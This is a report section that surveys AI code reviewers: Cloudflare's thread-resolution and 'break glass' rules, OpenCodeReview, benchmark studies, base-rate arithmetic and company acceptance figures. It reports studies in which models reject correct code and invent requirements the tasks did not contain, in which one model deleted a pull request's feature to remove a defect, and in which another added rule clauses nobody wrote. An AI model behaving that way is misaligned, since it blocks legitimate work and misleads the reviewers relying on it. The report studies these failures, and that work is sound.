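Cloudflare's AI reviewer runs again when an engineer adds new commits, and the average merge request gets 2.7 reviews. On each later run, the coordinator receives its previous comment, its comments on specific lines and the status of each thread. If the engineer has documented her endpoint, the coordinator leaves the finding out and the system closes its thread. If she has done nothing about it, the coordinator must report the finding again, even if the code hasn't changed.

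The developer can close the thread herself, and the AI reviewer leaves it closed unless the problem has become materially worse. If she replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the AI reviewer treats the finding as resolved. If she writes "I disagree", the coordinator reads her reasons and either closes the thread or posts a counterargument.

These rules stop the AI reviewer from repeating a false alarm after someone has explained why it is wrong, but they also let the engineer who wrote the change dismiss a correct finding. Cloudflare mentions no exception for critical findings or enforced rules, and no requirement that a second person agree to a "won't fix". A human reviewer who arrives later may see a resolved thread whether the engineer fixed the problem or declined to, and has to read the thread to find out which. If the engineer replied "I disagree", the reviewer also has to judge whether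 the coordinator was right to accept the objection.

Engineers can run the same agents and prompts on their own computers before they open a merge request, so some findings may never reach a colleague. Most engineers will presumably do this to fix problems early. But the results can vary between runs, so an engineer could also rerun the review until an unwelcome finding disappeared.

In urgent cases, a human reviewer at Cloudflare can override the AI by writing `break glass` in a comment, and the system approves the change regardless of the AI's findings. The system looks for this comment before the review starts, so an engineer can still release an emergency fix when a model provider is down. Cloudflare records each use, and engineers used the override in 0.6% of merge requests during the first month. People probably set the AI's findings aside more often than that, because a "won't fix"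 reply can have much the same effect.

### A more constrained design: OpenCodeReview

Cloudflare's specialists have considerable freedom in what they read. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source AI reviewer from Alibaba that sets more of the process in advance. The paper argues that a model free to explore a repository with general-purpose commands fills its context window with irrelevant text and gives less stable results.

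OpenCodeReview's rules are written checklists, each attached to a pattern of file paths. For every changed file, the program looks for a matching rule in four places, in order: instructions given for that run, the project's repository, the user's personal settings and the built-in defaults. It therefore always selects the same files and checklists for the same pull request, although the model's findings can vary. InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) lists built-in checks for common bugs and security holes, such as thread-safety errors and SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. A team would have to add its own architectural standards.

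Adding a project rule can remove a built-in check, because by default the project rule replaces the built-in rule for the same files. For example, a team that adds a rule requiring every endpoint in its API folder to have an OpenAPI entry could lose the check for SQL injection in the code that handles outside requests. A merge setting keeps both rules, but somebody has to know to choose it. The team would be unlikely to notice the loss from the review comments, since a missing check produces none.

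The program also skips generated code, unsupported file types, and any file whose diff would take up more than 80% of the model's context window. Some of the largest changes may therefore get no AI review, and unless the tool reports that it skipped a file, a human would see only a file without comments.

Each remaining file gets its own agent, which receives the diff, the checklist and a list of the other changed files. The agent can read up to 500 lines at a time, run searches that return up to 100 matches and view the diffs of other files, but it may comment only on its own. It stops after at most 30 rounds. This would work well enough for the undocumented endpoint, because the agent assigned to the new code could find the OpenAPI file and see that it has no matching entry. Problems that span several files, such as two modules that come to depend on each other, are harder to catch, because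 no agent is responsible for the whole change.

After each agent finishes, the same model runs again as a "reflector", which sees only the diff and the agent's comments. It deletes comments that the diff directly contradicts and can't add new ones. If the program can't read the reflector's answer, it keeps every comment. Cloudflare's coordinator may discard a finding because it seems speculative, so the reflector is less likely than the coordinator to remove a correct architectural finding. But the reflector also does little to remove false ones. For example, it has to keep a false claim that the repository has no OpenAPI entry, because checking that claim requires files outside the diff. OpenCodeReview then posts its comments on the relevant lines. The paper describes no approval verdict like Cloudflare's, so a human has to reach a verdict from the comments.

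Li and colleagues tested OpenCodeReview on 200 real pull requests for which experts had verified 1,505 review comments. Using Claude Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview posted 889 comments, and 301 of them matched one of the experts'. The review command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, posted 5,980 comments with the same model, and 435 matched. About 34% of OpenCodeReview's comments were matches, compared with 7% of Claude Code's, but OpenCodeReview covered only 20% of the experts' points, while Claude Code covered 29%. The pattern was the same for all five models that the researchers ran in both systems.

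The researchers, several of whom work at Alibaba, credit the reflector for much of the improvement in precision. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two systems also differ in their rules, tools and division of work. Some of the unmatched comments may also have been useful points that the experts had not listed. With Opus 4.6, a team that relied on OpenCodeReview would have had 5,091 fewer comments to read, but it would also have received 134 fewer that experts considered valid.

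## How accurately AI reviewers detect broken design rules

A company that lets an AI reviewer enforce its design rules needs to know how many breaches the reviewer misses and how often it reports one that isn't there. Cloudflare has described its system in unusual detail but gives neither figure. Reimann counts the violations the AI reviewer flagged but not how many were real. Researchers have tested parts of the job separately, such as judging code against written decisions, repairing planted breaches and finding bugs. Models generally do well when the evidence is in the code they are given and much worse when it is elsewhere.

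### Checking code against decision records

Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, came closest to testing the whole task. They took 980 ADRs from 109 GitHub repositories and had language models judge whether each repository's code followed them. Because some ADRs contained several decisions, there were 1,317 to judge even after the researchers excluded drafts and decisions that teams had rejected or replaced.

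Some repositories were too large for the models to read in full, so a search program picked the five code snippets whose meaning seemed closest to each decision. Marco-o1, a 7.6-billion-parameter model, read the decision and the snippets and chose one of three labels. "Compliant" meant the snippets clearly showed the decision in effect. "Not Compliant" meant they contradicted it or contained no trace of it. "Code is Insufficient to Answer" was for decisions that can't be checked in code, such as those about cost or how a team works. Three more models, Mistral-Nemo, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, then received the same material and Marco-o1's answer, and each gave its own label.

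On average, two of the four models chose the same label 83% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72, which the researchers call substantial. But the three validating models saw Marco-o1's answer before giving their own, so some of this agreement may be deference.

Three of the researchers also checked a sample of 305 decisions by hand. In the table, recall is the share of real violations that a model found, and precision is the share of its reported violations that were real.

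| Model | Correct labels overall | Recall on violations | Precision on violations | Unanswerable decisions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 91% | 88% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 85% | 77% | 75% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 85% | 87% | 92% |

The published percentages are precise enough to calculate the counts behind Marco-o1's results. Marco-o1 found 57 of the 65 violations in the sample and raised four false alarms. It did worse on the 61 decisions that can't be judged from the code, labelling 15 of them compliant. A human reviewer who saw that label would think the AI had checked the rule, even though the code didn't contain enough information to do so.

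The researchers examined 92 of the 305 decisions where models had made mistakes. Of these, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, such as how to use Docker or a particular cloud provider. Another 24 expressed broad principles, and 16 described how parts of a system interact. If a file breaks a ban on importing the database library, the import is visible in that file. But a decision to run every service in two data centres may be visible only in deployment settings, and a decision that one team must approve another's releases may not be visible in the repository at all.

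The models may have done poorly on deployment decisions partly because of the study's design. The researchers gave the models only source code in common programming languages, so the models probably never saw many of the configuration files they needed. Other parts of the design may have led the study to overstate the models' accuracy. The researchers judged each decision from the same snippets the models received, so they would not have counted a violation elsewhere in the repository as a miss. The models also judged whole repositories, whereas an AI reviewer has to notice when a single pull request departs from a decision the rest of the code follows.

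### What newer models add

Models with 8 to 15 billion parameters are small by 2026 standards, and companies use far more capable ones for review. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) reports encouraging results for rules that state exactly what code must do. Its tool used a commercial model to check ten code libraries against 275 clauses of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. On average, about 86% of the problems it flagged were real, and it found about 87% of the real problems. The 2,750 checks cost $542 in total.

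Broken rules are much harder to detect when nobody has stated them. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects, with 31 planted defects. Each model reviewed every pull request five times, with instructions to check it against the project's conventions and structure and fix any problems.

When the defect was visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name, the models repaired it in at least 14 of 15 runs. Nine pull requests broke an architecture rule, for example by having a module in the data layer import part of the web layer. Haiku repaired these in 5 of 45 runs, and Sonnet, the best of the three models, in 19. When a separate checker gave the models the location of the violation and the goal of the repair, they succeeded in 35 to 45 of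 the runs. A larger model did not make up for the missing information. Without the checker, Fable 5.1 produced a working repair in 45% of all runs on defective pull requests, and the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 in 46%.

These figures probably understate how often the models noticed a problem, because Wynter counted a repair only if it kept the new feature. In 44 of 125 runs, Fable 5.1 removed the defect by removing the feature, usually by deleting a file that the pull request had added. Six of the ten projects also had no instruction file for AI agents. An AI reviewer that receives the rules in writing, like Cloudflare's, should do better. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the experiment did not compare it with the cheaper option of giving the models the same rules as text.

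### What bug detection can and can't tell us

There is more evidence on how well current models find bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source repositories. Each task is a past pull request containing a bug that people confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people reported the other half afterward. The AI reviewer receives the repository as it was at the time, without any hint that there is a bug, and ranks its findings by severity.

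Claude Opus 5 included the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of tasks. It found 79.6% of the bugs human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had let through. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, found 47.7% overall. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the test, so the best score today is probably higher.

Breaking a design rule often doesn't cause a bug in this sense. The online shop's order page, for example, shows customers the right orders despite its forbidden query. The benchmark also excludes human comments about refactoring, naming and style, which probably removes most comments about architecture. It measures only the problems a reviewer misses. Opus 5 posted about six findings per review, and the study doesn't report how many of the findings that didn't match a benchmark problem were correct.

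In the benchmark, the odds of an AI reviewer finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the diff as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or running the code. On 800 further tasks from two large private repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks, which explained about a fifth of the drop. Most architectural breaches resemble bugs that aren't visible in the diff, because the rule they break is written elsewhere. Human reviewers were better than the AI at catching maintainability problems, the category closest to architecture, but worse at catching severe bugs.

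The AI reviewers read the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Sometimes they believed the author's explanation of the code. In a pull request to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the description both explained what a condition was supposed to do, and every model judged the condition correct although it did something else. In a pull request to Elasticsearch, a search engine, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Existing breaches of a design rule could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

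These failures fit Cloudflare's statement that its AI reviewer lacks architectural context. Retrieving the Codex gives the reviewer the rules, but some of that context may never have been written down.

Results from older models can be a misleading guide to current ones. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) tested GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, on 179 pull requests. The model raised only 10% of the quality issues that human reviewers had raised. The researchers read a sample of its other comments and judged about 40% of them meaningful, so a comment that no human made isn't necessarily a false alarm.

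### Rejecting correct code

False alarms do more harm when an AI reviewer can block a merge. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models reject correct code. They gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models could not run the code. The shortest of the three prompts called for only a yes or no. The second also required an explanation, and the third required both an explanation and a corrected version if the answer was no.

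On a set of Python tasks called HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions with the shortest prompt, 59% when it had to explain its answer, and 73% when it also had to offer a fix. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26%, 34% and 36%. Both models also accepted fewer buggy solutions with the longer prompts, so the extra instructions made them stricter but no better at telling correct code from buggy code. Mistral Small 3.1, however, rejected fewer correct solutions when it had to explain its answer.

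Jin and Chen classified the reasons that models gave in 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48%, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an input that would make the code fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that the task didn't contain. A vague design rule gives an AI reviewer even more room to invent requirements. For example, a reviewer given the rule that controllers must be thin could treat any controller over 50 lines as a violation.

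None of the five models is current, but the tendency hasn't disappeared. Wynter also gave the three newer Claude models five pull requests with no defect. When the models worked alone, they usually edited the code anyway, possibly in part because they had been told to fix any problems.

Jin and Chen tried to reduce wrong rejections when a model rejects code and proposes a fix. A program runs the original code and the fix on the same tests, and overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fix either changes nothing or breaks something. In a separate run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this cut wrong rejections on HumanEval from 46% to 9%, but the share of buggy solutions accepted rose from 1.9% to 3.1%.

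The remedy would overturn correct findings about architectural rules. The shop's order page passes every test even though it contains the forbidden query, and it would still pass if the developer moved the query into a service, so the program would classify the fix as unnecessary.

### Why an accurate reviewer can still be wrong most of the time

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 pull requests break a design rule, and that an AI reviewer catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It misses two breaches and posts 18 correct findings and 49 false alarms, so only 27% of its findings are correct. It still judges 949 of the 1,000 pull requests correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, even though a reviewer that approved everything would be 98% accurate.

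The result depends heavily on how common breaches are and how often the AI flags a change that breaks no rule. The table varies both and keeps the catch rate at 90%.

| Breaches per 1,000 changes | Compliant changes wrongly flagged | True findings | False alarms | Share of findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
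| 2 | 5% | about 2 | 50 | 3% |

The last row is plausible. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) examined 7,480 commits in 96 projects whose instruction files for AI agents stated architectural rules, and confirmed only 14 that broke one, or about two in 1,000. The true rate was probably higher, because the program that checked the commits could not test about half of the sentences that stated a rule. Some of these sentences, for example, named parts of the system that did not correspond to folders. Reviewers may also have caught some breaches before they entered the project's history.

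In Su and colleagues' sample, about one in five decisions was broken, and 93% of the violations that Marco-o1 reported were real. It wrongly reported a violation for only four of the 240 decisions that were not broken, or 1.7%. But if 2% of pull requests broke a rule and the model's error rates stayed the same, nearly half of the violations it reported would be false alarms.

If an AI reviewer checks pull requests against 50 rules and wrongly reports a violation of each rule once in 1,000 checks, about 5% of compliant pull requests will get at least one false alarm. Every new rule raises that percentage, which is a reason to leave out rules that prevent little harm.

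The absence of a finding is much more reliable than a finding. In the original example, the AI reviewer flags nothing in 933 pull requests, and only two of them break a rule. A human who assumes that unflagged pull requests follow the rules will nearly always be right, but those two breaches will reach the shared code unless something else catches them.

*ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool whose messages reflect how reliable each check is. The tool reports an architectural violation when a program can establish from file paths and imports that a change crosses a forbidden boundary, but warns of a possible violation when a language model has to judge what the code is for. A company could make the same distinction when deciding whether to block a change, and require stronger evidence for rules that produce many false alarms.

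### When the same model writes and reviews the code

Many companies use the same AI to write code and to review it. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and would benefit if companies saw this practice as a problem.

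The main risk is a shared blind spot, a type of mistake that a model tends both to make and to overlook. If a coding agent wasn't given the rule that the shop's pages may not query the database, a reviewer that uses the same model and the same information probably won't catch a breach of it. Adding more reviews helps only if they miss different breaches. Two AI reviewers that each miss 10% of breaches will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they always miss the same ones.

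*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors. Pairing one Claude review with one by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also lacks the raw output of the Claude reviews, so that half of the comparison is hard to verify.

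Different models also share blind spots. Song cites research by Kim and colleagues that tested more than 350 models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A model might also judge its own work too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge the same action differently when the context implies that they took it themselves, and that the effect is largest for incorrect code. Other evidence suggests that models prefer their own code mostly because of its style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's more than 60% of the time. Much of Claude's preference was for documented code, and the preference mostly disappeared once the researchers removed differences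 in style. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little sign of bias when models had to accept or reject corrections that a program had already verified. Many architectural findings lack such verification, so these reassuring results may not apply to them.

For design rules, a different source of information probably helps more than a different model. Wynter's agents repaired far more architectural breaches after a checker pointed them out, even though the model stayed the same. A dependency test would catch the query in the order page no matter which model wrote it. Where no such test is possible, the company depends on human reviewers, who often lack the necessary information too. In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, but only 18% said reviewers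 regularly have enough context to judge a change's architectural impact.

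## What organisations report: flagged, blocked, dismissed and overridden

Companies that use AI reviewers rarely publish how often the findings are right. Instead they publish counts from daily use, such as how many findings the AI posted, how many changes it blocked and how often developers edited the code afterwards. These counts cover far more code than any benchmark, but they record how people responded to findings, and people sometimes ignore correct findings or act on wrong ones.

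### Five meanings of "rejection rate"

Suppose the online shop's AI reviewer checks 1,000 pull requests in a month and posts 400 findings. Forty of these are blocking findings, on 30 pull requests. Developers dismiss 120 findings without changing anything, people override the AI on three pull requests, and 50 pull requests never merge.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
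| Findings per change | 400 findings | 1,000 pull requests | 0.4 |
| Share of findings that block | 40 blocking findings | 400 findings | 10% |
| Dismissal rate | 120 dismissed findings | 400 findings | 30% |
| Override rate | 3 overridden pull requests | 1,000 pull requests | 0.3% |
| Share never merged | 50 pull requests | 1,000 pull requests | 5% |

The shop could truthfully say that its developers reject the AI's judgement 30% of the time or 0.3% of the time. The override rate is especially easy to misread because on most pull requests there is nothing to override. Three overrides among the 30 pull requests that the AI blocked is a rate of 10%.

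The share of pull requests that never merge depends on local custom. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied Beko, a home appliance company where developers reject a pull request because the change is unnecessary or badly timed, not because the code is poor. The researchers therefore did not treat acceptance as a sign of quality.

### Cloudflare's figures

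Cloudflare has published two sets of figures. The table shows the ones that bear on its Codex.

| | March 10 to April 9, 2026 | By August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge requests reviewed | 48,095 | Not given |
| Codex findings | 9,654 | About 230,000 |
| Most serious findings | 224 rated critical | Almost 16,000 that led to withheld approval |
| Overrides | 288 | Not given |
| False alarms | Not given | Not given |

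In the first month, the Codex specialist produced about one finding for every five merge requests. It classed 2.3% of the findings as critical, 46% as warnings and 52% as suggestions. There may be fewer separate problems than findings, because the AI reviewer repeats an unfixed finding each time it runs, and Cloudflare doesn't say whether its count includes the repeats.

The 288 overrides come to 0.6% of all merge requests, the figure Cloudflare says it is proudest of. But Cloudflare doesn't say how many merge requests the AI blocked. The seven specialists reported 7,425 critical findings, and one is enough to block a merge. If those findings fell in 3,000 merge requests, people overrode nearly 10% of the blocks, or about 4% if they fell in 7,000. Some overrides may not have been responses to findings, since an engineer with an urgent fix can ask for one before the review starts. Cloudflare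 gives no separate figure for overrides of Codex findings.

The April data also contain some inconsistencies. Cloudflare reports 159,103 findings in total, but the figures for the seven specialists add up to 145,207. The general reviewer that handles trivial changes may have produced the rest. Cloudflare also says the security specialist had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but by its own numbers the code quality specialist's was 8.6%.

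By August, the AI reviewer had flagged close to 230,000 violations of the Codex and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, or about 7%. That share depends heavily on how many standards Cloudflare has promoted from "approved" to "enforced". Promoting more would probably raise it even if engineers kept writing the same code.

Reimann opens the post by saying that the AI reviewer blocked 16,000 merges in the past four months, but later gives the same number as violations that led to withheld approval since the Codex began. This leaves both the period and the number of blocked merges unclear. One merge request can contain several violations, so if the average was two, the AI held up only 8,000 merge requests. Withheld approval also doesn't always prevent a merge.

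If four months is right, the AI reviewer flagged about 57,000 violations a month, six times as many as in the first month. Reimann doesn't explain the increase, but Cloudflare may have added standards, connected more repositories or counted differently. The post also doesn't report how many violations developers dismissed or how many blocks people overrode. If one in ten withheld approvals was a mistake, engineers had about 1,600 of these mistakes to dispute or work around.

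Cloudflare also uses an AI agent to check design documents against the Codex before anyone writes the code. Between the start of May and August, it reviewed almost 600 documents in more than 3,200 runs, because it runs again when a document changes or someone asks. It rated 65% of its findings major, 29% minor and 6% critical. These ratings depend partly on whether a rule uses MUST or SHOULD, so they may reflect the wording of the standards more than the severity of the design problems. Reimann doesn't give the most useful number, which is how often a finding led someone to change a design. Changing a design at this stage takes little work and could spare a human reviewer from rejecting finished code.

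### A closer look at company-specific rules

The most detailed public data on an AI reviewer applying a company's own rules come from GA technologies in Japan. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, studied Kleene, a system they built there. It uses a language model to turn past review comments into written rules, then applies those rules to new code. Developers run it on their own work before opening a pull request, so it advises them and doesn't block anything.

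Over 65 days in the summer of 2026, Kleene had a chance to apply 464 rules. It cited 259 of them in draft findings, 195 in findings shown to developers, and 94, about 20% of the 464, in findings it recorded as prompting a code change.

Counting findings instead of rules gives different results. Kleene drafted 1,799 findings that cited a rule, and 190 of them (11%) led to a recorded change. The share is 21% if we count only the 885 findings that Kleene did not withhold. In 51 of the 190 cases, Kleene was running in a mode that makes repairs automatically, so the change doesn't show that a developer agreed.

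Kleene withheld about half of its drafts. Before it reports a problem, it must check whether the problem could cause a fault or future maintenance work, whether it affects others who write similar code, and whether the reasons would persuade the developer. The last test is almost certain to raise the acceptance rate, but it could also remove a correct finding about a rule that developers dislike.

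Asada and colleagues then examined 79 of the counted comments, covering 12 of the rules and excluding the comments they had used to select the rules. Forty-five of the 79 called for no change, although 27 of those 45 stated that the rule applied. Some of Kleene's comments described the work as something that could wait, and others stated that the code already achieved the rule's purpose. A team that kept only the most frequently cited rules would therefore be counting many comments that called for no change.

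The rules had also drifted from what people originally wrote. Later comments cited 56 clauses from these 12 rules. The original human comments stated only two of them outright. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a person had said, and the researchers found no source for the other 16. In one case, a reviewer had asked a colleague to set a minimum and maximum number of IDs in an API schema. Kleene's rule added that work which grows with the length of a list can slow a service down. Two months later, Kleene used that addition to object to a notification sent from inside a loop, and recorded the problem as fixed. The objection may well have been sound, but it enforced a requirement that the reviewer had not written.

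Kleene never cited 205 of the 464 rules. Developers may have followed them, the situations they cover may not have come up, or Kleene may have overlooked breaches. The researchers could not tell which, because the system doesn't record which rules it reads. Cloudflare would face the same problem with a Codex rule that never produces a finding.

The study also tested whether Claude Opus 5 would raise unwanted findings. In each of ten cases, the researchers gave the model one of the rules and a code change that either fell outside the rule or met one of its exceptions. In four of them, the model still asked for a change that the researchers had ruled out in advance. Ten constructed cases can't establish a rate, but none of the companies discussed here has published a better figure for its own design rules.

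### What counts as acting on a comment

Other companies and researchers report how often developers act on an AI reviewer's comments. They define "acting on" a comment in different ways, and most of the systems look mainly for bugs and poor style.

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses to check code against 219 rules about bugs, security, readability and performance. ByteDance counts a comment as accepted if someone later changes any of the lines it refers to. For Go code, the acceptance rate reached 26.7%, compared with 35% to 46% for human comments. People who checked samples of the AI's comments judged up to 75% of them correct. If the 75% and 26.7% figures applied to the same comments, at least 48 in every 100 were correct but led to no change.

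At ByteDance, developers changed the flagged lines after 31.5% of comments about spelling errors, but after only 11.5% of those about SQL injection. The SQL injection comments were rare, so the second figure is imprecise. It could mean that many of them were false alarms, that developers ignored real dangers, or that they fixed the problem somewhere else. The last possibility matters for design rules because ByteDance's method would count a comment as ignored if the fix was made elsewhere. For example, if an AI reviewer comments on an undocumented endpoint and the engineer adds the missing entry to the OpenAPI file, the flagged lines stay the same.

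Developers can also change a flagged line for unrelated reasons. To account for this, a company would need to know how often similar lines change when nobody has commented on them, which ByteDance does not report.

ByteDance also retires accurate rules that developers ignore. The acceptance rate rose from about 20% to 26.7% in the weeks after it began removing weak rules, so part of the rise probably came from dropping unpopular comments. Retiring ignored rules is sensible for a rule against unexplained numbers in code, but it could be harmful for architectural standards, because breaches of a rule that developers keep ignoring may be accumulating.

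Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, uses a similar measure. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and posted over 54,000 comments in a year. Over a few days in July 2025, developers changed the flagged lines after 38.7% of the AI's comments and 44.45% of human comments.

The company also trains its system to raise this number. Atlassian says a small model predicts from the text of each draft comment whether a developer will change the code, and the system posts only comments that score high enough. When Atlassian extended the tool to all its repositories, the rate fell from about 40% to 33%, then recovered after the company retrained the model on more data. A filter like this may favour comments that are easy to act on. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* says the tool targets the issues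 developers most often act on, which are readability, bugs and maintainability. A finding that requires two days of restructuring could score badly even if it is the most important one in the pull request.

Atlassian's reviewer also checks code against written standards, which Atlassian says it reads from the company's internal documents. In one example Atlassian gives, the reviewer flagged working code because it used an unapproved framework. The company doesn't publish separate figures for these findings.

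Google's AutoCommenter, described in 2024, checks code in four programming languages against the company's written best practices. Asada and colleagues cite an estimate that developers resolved nearly 40% of its comments. AutoCommenter is an early example of applying written standards on a large scale, although best practices for a programming language do not usually govern which parts of a system may depend on which.

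Cihan and colleagues studied 4,335 pull requests at Beko, of which 1,568 came after the company introduced a reviewer based on GPT-4. Of the reviewer's 1,408 labelled comments on merged pull requests, developers marked 73.8% "Resolved" and 26.2% "Won't Fix" or "Closed". The share marked "Resolved" ranged from 55% to 90% between projects. Beko required pull request authors to label every comment, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have chosen "Resolved" without following the suggestion.

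Public projects on GitHub show much lower rates. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, collected 22,326 comments by AI tools that run through GitHub Actions, the site's automation service. They had language models judge whether later edits dealt with the problems raised in a subset of these comments and in 1,166 human ones. Developers addressed 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool, and 60% of the human ones. The tools mostly ran older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 40% of the most popular tool's comments contained no specific suggestion to act on.

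Here too, the rate depended heavily on which comments were counted. The researchers hand-labelled a sample drawn only from comments on files that somebody later edited. In that sample, developers had addressed 36% of the comments from tools that comment on particular lines. In the full set, the rates for those tools were 6.5% and 19.2%.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of comments from the company's AI reviewer, which looks for bugs. The rate was 53% on pull requests written by people and 46% on those written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors often made the changes with the help of Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. In those cases, the same model may have produced both the comment and the decision to act on it, with a person approving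 the result.

OpenAI deliberately favours fewer, more reliable comments. Trębacz and colleagues say a finding is worth posting when this value is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a finding has a 60% chance of being right and would save an hour of work. It takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Its expected value is 36 − 10 − 8, or 18 minutes, so the AI reviewer should post it. If checking means reading several files for 45 minutes, the value falls to −17 minutes and the AI reviewer should not post it. Architectural findings often take that long to check, and their benefits may come years later. If a company counts only immediate savings, its AI reviewer will rarely report architectural problems.

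| Source and setting | What the AI mainly checks | What counts as acting on a comment | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cihan and colleagues, Beko | General code quality | The author labels it "Resolved" | 73.8% | Not given |
| Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI | Bugs | The author changes the code | 52.7% | Not given |
| Asada and colleagues, on Google's AutoCommenter | Written best practices | Developers resolve the comment | Nearly 40% | Not given |
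| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, Atlassian | Bugs, readability and maintainability | Someone changes the flagged lines | 38.7% | 44.45% |
| Sun and colleagues, ByteDance | Bugs, security, readability and performance | Someone changes the flagged lines | 26.7% | 35% to 46% |
| Asada and colleagues, GA technologies | Company-specific rules | Kleene records a fix | 21% | Not given |
| Sun and colleagues, GitHub Actions | General code quality | A language model judges that later edits dealt with it | 0.9% to 19.2% | 60% |

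These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the systems. Comparing AI and human comments within one setting is safer, and in all three settings with both figures, developers acted on human comments more often. The human comments were not necessarily more accurate, because developers may find it harder to ignore a colleague they will see again.

### Faster reviews and fewer human comments

Several companies judge their AI reviewers by how quickly pull requests merge. At Atlassian, pull requests with AI comments merged in a median of 14.35 hours, against 20.73 hours for those without. They also had 35.6% fewer human comments, with an average of 2.87 instead of 4.45. The two groups may have contained different kinds of changes, but merge times and the number of human comments also fell across the company after the AI's wide release.

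Tantithamthavorn and colleagues interpret the drop in human comments as a lighter workload for reviewers. That is probably part of the explanation, since a person has no reason to point out a typo that the AI has already caught. But the number of comments would also fall if reviewers read the code less carefully. To find out whether that happened, Atlassian would need to check whether the missing comments were only remarks about typos, which would be harmless to lose, or included questions about design.

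At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, and the number of human comments barely changed. Results varied widely between projects. In one, the time roughly halved and human comments fell from 0.37 to 0.08 per pull request. One developer surveyed worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

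Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025) reports that its AI reviewer supported over 90% of the company's pull requests, more than 600,000 a month. In early studies of 5,000 repositories, the median time to complete a pull request fell by 10% to 20%. The reviewer mostly comments on bugs and style, though teams can add their own guidelines. Microsoft doesn't say how often its developers accept the comments or how often the comments are correct.

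OpenAI says fewer merged pull requests later needed a bug fix, which is a more relevant outcome. It gives no number, and other improvements over the same period could have contributed to the drop.

OpenAI also blocks changes automatically, but on security grounds. *Codex主管Tibo*, 龙's Chinese-language report on a September 2026 podcast, quotes Tibo Sottiaux, who leads the company's work on Codex, as saying that every pull request must pass an AI security scan and that the system blocks any it flags from merging. The report gives no figures for blocks, false alarms or overrides.

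### Why people might rarely override the AI

A low override rate can mean that the AI's findings are accurate, that overriding them takes too much effort, or that people comply without checking.

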